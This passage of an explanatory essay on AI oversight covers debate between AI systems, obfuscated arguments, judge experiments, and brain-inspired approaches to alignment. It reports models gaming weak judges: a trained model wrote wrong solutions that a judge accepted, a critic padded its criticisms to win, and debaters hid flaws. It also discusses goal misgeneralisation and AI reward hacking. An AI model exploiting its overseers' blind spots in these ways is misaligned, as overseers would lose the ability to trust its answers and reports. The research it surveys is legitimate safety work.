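But 20 bits is only about four words of English. Whether a remark is sarcastic or an argument is fair can depend on a whole passage, and nobody has shown that such judgements can be split into four-word pieces. A low-bandwidth system might therefore be too weak to compete with one whose judges read whole passages. Testing every input shows only that no single input misleads a judge. The system could still reach a foolish conclusion from sensible answers if its instructions for combining them were bad.

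### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the 1,024-step calculation, Bob could redo every step, so he knew where Alice had gone wrong. Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains a factor.

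Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. He can't tell which without narrowing down the position of a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a number this large. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked again, and he faces the same problem. The judge sees Alice answer every challenge while Bob fails to find a mistake.

This is an *obfuscated argument*. Here Bob could explain the quick test, but many subjects have no such test. In earlier experiments where people debated physics questions, dishonest debaters often built arguments whose flaws their opponents couldn't find. The judge can't simply reject every long argument that someone doubts, because a dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

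The rules could instead require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because the written argument can be far too long for the AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns points for showing that Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she named.

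Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw from both players.

Bob could also try to defeat a correct argument by doubting every part of it a little. The method protects Alice only if her argument is *stable*. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

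$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has a $\rho$ of 100, and a 1 per cent doubt about each step could, at worst, remove all confidence in its conclusion.

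Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question in her argument. If she can't, or if her only argument is unstable, the method may reject a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because Bob can still defeat false claims on average without using vastly more computation than Alice. But in their proof, Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time.

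The reward for honesty can also be so small that training might not pick it up. With ten further levels below the original claim and a $\rho$ of 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of $1/4^{11}$, or about one four-millionth of a point. The original version of the theorem also defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The proposal is still a theorem about idealised players and needs experiments with real ones.

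### Experiments with human and model judges

In the first debate experiments with real questions, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about stories they had no time to read properly. Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates between people about a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the experimenters assign the consultant an answer that is correct only half the time.

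In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help, and weaker models acting as judges went from 48 to 76 per cent. Worryingly, under consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

The debaters in these experiments could read something that the judge couldn't, so they had more information but weren't necessarily more intelligent. A superhuman system might show its overseer all the evidence and still be the only one able to understand it. When Zachary Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind tried debates without private information in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only if the critic was better than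 the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the newest large study with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters also had no private text. Each of the 507 participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side made three short statements, and then chose again.

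Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who questioned a single consultant instead. The rise was statistically significant, but it only took people from below the level of a coin toss to a little above it. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, and since each group had fewer than 100 people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The earlier study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used a similar design with claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues report that people's accuracy improved less in that study, though from a higher starting point.

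Combining judges' answers helped more. Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers after the debates and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, which raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing a debate with one another barely changed people's accuracy, which was about 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Judgements that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were rated that high.

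The same debates gave mixed results when models judged them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement. A company that replaces its human judges with a weaker model to save time can't assume that debate will help the model as it helped people.

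Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined how well oversight works as the machine gets further ahead of its overseer. They had models of different abilities play four games that represent oversight, and measured general ability in *Elo* points, the units used to rate chess players. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised stronger ones, which then supervised even stronger ones. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent for a wargame.

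For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent. Debate did much better, but it would still fail almost half the time, and success rates fell further with stronger systems. Because the estimates extend measured trends using a mathematical model, the difference between the methods is more reliable than any particular figure for future systems.

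### Errors that extra time does not cure

The polynomial-time judge is limited by time, but not by fatigue, inconsistency or wishful thinking. People have all three faults, and more time fixes only some of them. Rest helps with fatigue, and judging the same debate twice or having several people vote can help with inconsistency. If each of 101 judges is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

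Voting makes a wrong verdict more likely when the judges share a strong enough bias. If a common false belief leaves each judge with only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 judges is right about 2 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A debate follows only one line of argument, so one debater may build a case on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested training judges, giving more weight to better ones and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

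The same problem appears when the judges are copies of one model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. When the copies discussed a debate in groups of three, those in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not account for all of the improvement.

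Training makes a consistent error more dangerous than a random one, because the system in training can learn to exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The reward for each answer was the average of eight votes by the judge, which evened out its inconsistencies but not its biases. As training went on, the model's rewards rose while its answers got worse, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Human judges also make predictable errors, and Shi and colleagues warn that mistakes people make under time pressure can become part of what an AI system learns.

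Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model as a critic that argued each solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. With an even weaker judge, the model cheated sooner, but letting it reply to the critic made up for this.

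At first, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge as well. Flash Lite was biased towards long criticisms, so the critic made them longer and longer and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words. The limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake, but they had not found a way to keep the debate fair without it.

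## A small part of the brain steering a larger one, as a model for AI

In the human brain, a small and fairly simple part may direct a much larger one without following its reasoning. Debate and similar methods work differently, because they rely on a weaker judge to check a stronger system's arguments. Some AI safety researchers want to copy parts of the brain's arrangement. Others take the opposite lesson from biology, that a simple process can produce a capable learner that then pursues something else.

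### What fits in a genome

The case for thinking that the brain works this way starts with the size of the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair takes one of four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits:

$(3 \times 10^9) \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} \approx 750\ \text{megabytes}$

An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion, so a list of the neuron on the far side of each synapse would need about

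$10^{14} \times 36 = 3.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$

That is 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take 17,000 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. The genome can't contain a list of the adult brain's connections, so it has to supply rules for growing them, rules for changing them with experience, and something that makes the changes useful to the animal.

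Despite this calculation, the genome could specify a good deal of useful wiring in a newborn's brain, provided the wiring is regular enough. A short rule can produce a large structure, just as the instruction "repeat this tile" can describe a floor of any size. Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They compressed the parameters of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then used the compressed version to generate new networks. Before any training, some of these performed nearly as well as the fully trained originals.

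### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computation, developed this idea into a detailed model. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He thinks these regions start life producing useless output, like a network with random parameters, and become useful only by learning. The *Steering Subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains circuits that evolved for particular jobs and work from birth.

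Some of these circuits act alone. One in the mouse's brainstem detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird, and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The genome couldn't have attached the running circuit to the visual cortex instead, because although the cortex may learn to recognise birds, nobody can say in advance which of its neurons will do so.

The same difficulty affects anything a person learns to want. The brainstem has no concept of a cake or a kitchen. Byrnes's answer is a set of predictors, which learn to translate activity in the cortex into terms the Steering Subsystem can use. In a simplified case, they work like this:

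1. A child bites into a cake for the first time. The brainstem detects sugar, starts the flow of saliva and sends out a reward signal.
2. The predictors compare what happened with what they had forecast, and adjust so that the cortical activity that came just before the bite will lead them to forecast sugar.
3. The next day, the child thinks of fetching some cake. Much of the same cortical activity returns, and the predictors forecast sugar again.
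4. The Steering Subsystem combines this forecast with others, such as one for effort. If the total is good, it sends a signal that strengthens the thought, and the child heads for the kitchen.

The adjustment in the second step needs only simple arithmetic. If $p$ is the forecast, $r$ is what happened and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, then

$p_{\text{new}} = p + \alpha\,(r - p)$

With a learning rate of 0.5 and sugar counted as 1, the forecast rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 over three cakes. If the fourth cake contains no sugar, the forecast drops to about 0.44.

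This resembles *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares the brain to a type of reinforcement learning called actor-critic, where one component chooses actions and another predicts their value. In his account, the brain makes many such predictions instead of one.

### How well neuroscience supports the model

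There is good evidence for parts of this. Neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, so their firing behaves much like the term $(r - p)$. Songbirds seem to apply the same mechanism to something they have learned. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how well its own attempts match it.

The claim that the cortex starts out useless is much more contentious. Byrnes says that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules, would probably disagree, as would people who liken evolution to pre-training. He cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who hold that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at birth. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether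 newborns who stick out their tongues are copying adults, because flashing lights and bursts of music can produce the same response. Byrnes says he can't tell how many neuroscientists share his view, because few of them have posed the question this way.

New maps of the mouse brain show a pattern that Byrnes would predict. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) note that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. They suggest that a learning region grows by repeating a standard unit, while each built-in reaction needs special parts. However, a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute, and a region built from repeated units could still have useful wiring at birth. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support,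 since Byrnes inspired the idea and helped with the writing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also endorses the model, but its author had already proposed something similar in 2016.

### What Byrnes infers about AI

Byrnes applies the model to a future AGI that learns as he thinks the brain does. Its programmers would write the learning rules and the reward function, which decides what to reward, but not its knowledge or plans. If they wanted it to cure Alzheimer's disease, they would have to refer to a concept somewhere in a huge, unlabelled structure that the machine had built itself. The same problem arose in evolution with reproduction. The genome could not attach a reward to the idea of having many descendants, which some people never form.

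Byrnes sorts possible rewards into three groups. Some, such as a reward for curiosity, may be necessary for a machine to become intelligent at all. Others produce the rest of human motivation, including sympathy and guilt. The third group contains everything a programmer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance. He expects developers to use the first and third groups and leave out the second, because intelligence doesn't depend on it. His evidence is that some people with very little sympathy or guilt are highly capable. They can answer questions about ethics correctly but have no wish to act on the answers.

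Rewarding an AI for increasing a bank balance would work well until it became capable enough to borrow or steal the money. Byrnes therefore considers two safer designs, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, though nobody yet knows how to build either. In *controlled AGI*, developers would choose rewards meant to keep the machine doing what its supervisors want. In *social-instinct AGI*, they would work out how the brain produces sympathy and similar drives, and build a version of them into the machine.

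These conclusions apply less directly to language models, which get most of their abilities from predicting human text. A model may pick up human-like motives from that text without having a brainstem. Developers usually add rewards based on people's preferences afterwards, as Chen and Macosko note. Byrnes's argument about missing social instincts assumes instead that a machine gets its motives mainly from rewards. It is uncertain how much protection motives learned from text would provide.

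### Evolution's failure, if it was one

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a warning about AI from human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but the people it produced plan for food, sex, comfort and status, and seldom for how many copies of their genes reach the next generation. For most of history, these goals led to children anyway. Then people invented reliable contraception, and many chose to have few children or none.

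Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could go wrong in the same way. Training selects parameters for the behaviour they produce, and several different goals might produce good behaviour during training. A substitute for the intended goal may even have an advantage if it is simpler to pursue, just as avoiding pain takes far less thought than calculating how every injury would affect one's descendants. The substitute would go unnoticed until the system met circumstances in which the two goals led to different behaviour.

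Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour doesn't keep up with. He mainly argues that evolution never adjusts a mind directly. It changes the genome, which sets up a learning process and some rewards, and that process then shapes the mind. Training adjusts the AI model's parameters at every step, so it corresponds to what happens within one person's lifetime. Learning within a lifetime is also far faster than evolution. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old baby has already had 4 million waking seconds to learn from, while natural selection can't act on that baby's number of children for many years.

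He also denies that modern people are like a trained system that went astray after release. A person who loves ice cream grew up with it and learned to want it because eating it was rewarding, rather than bringing tastes learned on the savannah into the modern world. He attributes humanity's rapid progress to the start of culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

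Pope is right that evolution is a bad guide to how often training will miss its target. A developer can examine a model partway through training, change the data and start again. But the original argument depends only on the possibility that good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one goal, and experiments with machines show this. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end. Training adjusted the agent's parameters directly, yet the agent still learned the wrong goal. In Pope's favour, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake less common.

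Comparing training with a lifetime also doesn't remove the mismatch. Chen and Macosko describe refined sugar as a human example of *reward hacking*, in which a learner gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Their AI example is a program that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more by circling to collect bonuses. Byrnes argued in 2021 that evolution was the wrong picture of how people will build AGI, yet he expects trouble from any system that keeps learning on its own, because it will discover options its rewards did not allow for.

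Evolution may not have failed. Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that a species with 8 billion members is a great success in evolutionary terms. That is true so far, but birth rates in more than half of all countries are now too low to keep their populations steady without immigration. Effective contraception has been common for only two or three generations, which is too short to tell whether natural selection will offset its effect on birth rates.

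### Borrowing from the brain

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) assess eight ways of using neuroscience to make AI safer, from simulating whole brains in physical detail to examining AI models with methods that neuroscientists developed for animals. They want to copy useful features, such as the stability of human vision, rather than everything about people, who also wage wars and have systematic biases. An invisible change to a photograph of a chihuahua can make an image-recognition network label it a microwave, a mistake no person would make.

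Their proposal to work out the brain's reward functions is closest to Byrnes's. They stress that these functions differ from the fixed scores in most AI systems, because there are many of them, they change with age, and some fade once a need is met. If a machine gets one point for each paperclip, the millionth is worth as much as the first, so the machine never has a reason to stop. If it is instead rewarded for getting closer to a target of 100, making the 101st paperclip loses it a point. A target like this would make some disasters less likely, but Bostrom has pointed out that the machine might still use unlimited resources to make sure it had counted correctly.

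Developers can't yet infer the brain's reward functions from recordings of its activity, because quite different functions can explain the same recordings. A model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain activity equally well. Scores on standard tests that compare image-recognition models with the visual system stayed flat for six years, while scores on other AI benchmarks rose quickly.

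A second proposal is to train AI models on brain recordings. Speech models adjusted to match scans of people listening to stories did better at tasks that depend on meaning. The attempt most relevant to safety adjusted language models using scans of people making moral decisions. It found no benefit, possibly because there was too little data. Recordings are also an expensive way to learn what people think. According to Mineault and colleagues, researchers have extracted about 7 bits per second from brain scans and up to 13 from implanted electrodes, well below the 39 of ordinary speech. They conclude that recordings are worth collecting only when people can't report the answer or when recording costs less per bit than asking them.

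A later experiment was based on research on empathy, which has found that some of the brain activity involved in feeling pain also occurs when a person watches someone else in pain. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about others more as they process statements about themselves. In the main test, a burglar asks which of two rooms to search, and the model can protect its more valuable possession by lying. Lies fell from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent of answers in a small model and from 100 to 2.7 per cent in the largest. However, the training examples closely resembled the test, and telling a burglar the truth is a questionable measure of good character. The result shows that this training can change a specific behaviour, but not that it gives a model anything like concern for others.

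### One kind of brain as evidence

In the brain, a simple set of rewards can influence a far more capable learner for a lifetime. Nearly everyone eats, sleeps and avoids injury, including people who can't explain any of the circuits involved. These rewards influence what the learner wants, but the brainstem doesn't check the learner's work and can't reject a bad plan if the predictors forecast a good result. The brain is therefore poor evidence for methods in which a weaker judge examines a stronger system's arguments.

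The Steering Subsystem's influence also has limits. People fast, take vows of celibacy and die for causes. They can even alter the subsystem deliberately, for example by taking a drug to reduce appetite. A machine that could rewrite its own reward function would have far more power to alter what steers it.

All vertebrates have both a cortex-like region and a hypothalamus, and flies may have something similar. But these animals inherited much of the arrangement from common ancestors, so they are not independent tests of it. Their learning regions vary greatly in relative size. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of such regions, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's, according to figures Byrnes cites. Only humans have learned enough to invent contraception, so there is only one example of what happens when the learning regions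 become that capable.

The brain's steering arrangement also came from a long series of failures that have left few traces. Over roughly 500 million years, animals whose rewards led them badly astray tended to die young or leave no offspring, so the surviving designs are the ones that worked. A brainstem and its cortex also share one body, so neither can outlive the other. An AI system and its supervisors don't depend on each other in this way, and a developer can't safely find a good reward function by letting most of the bad ones run their course.
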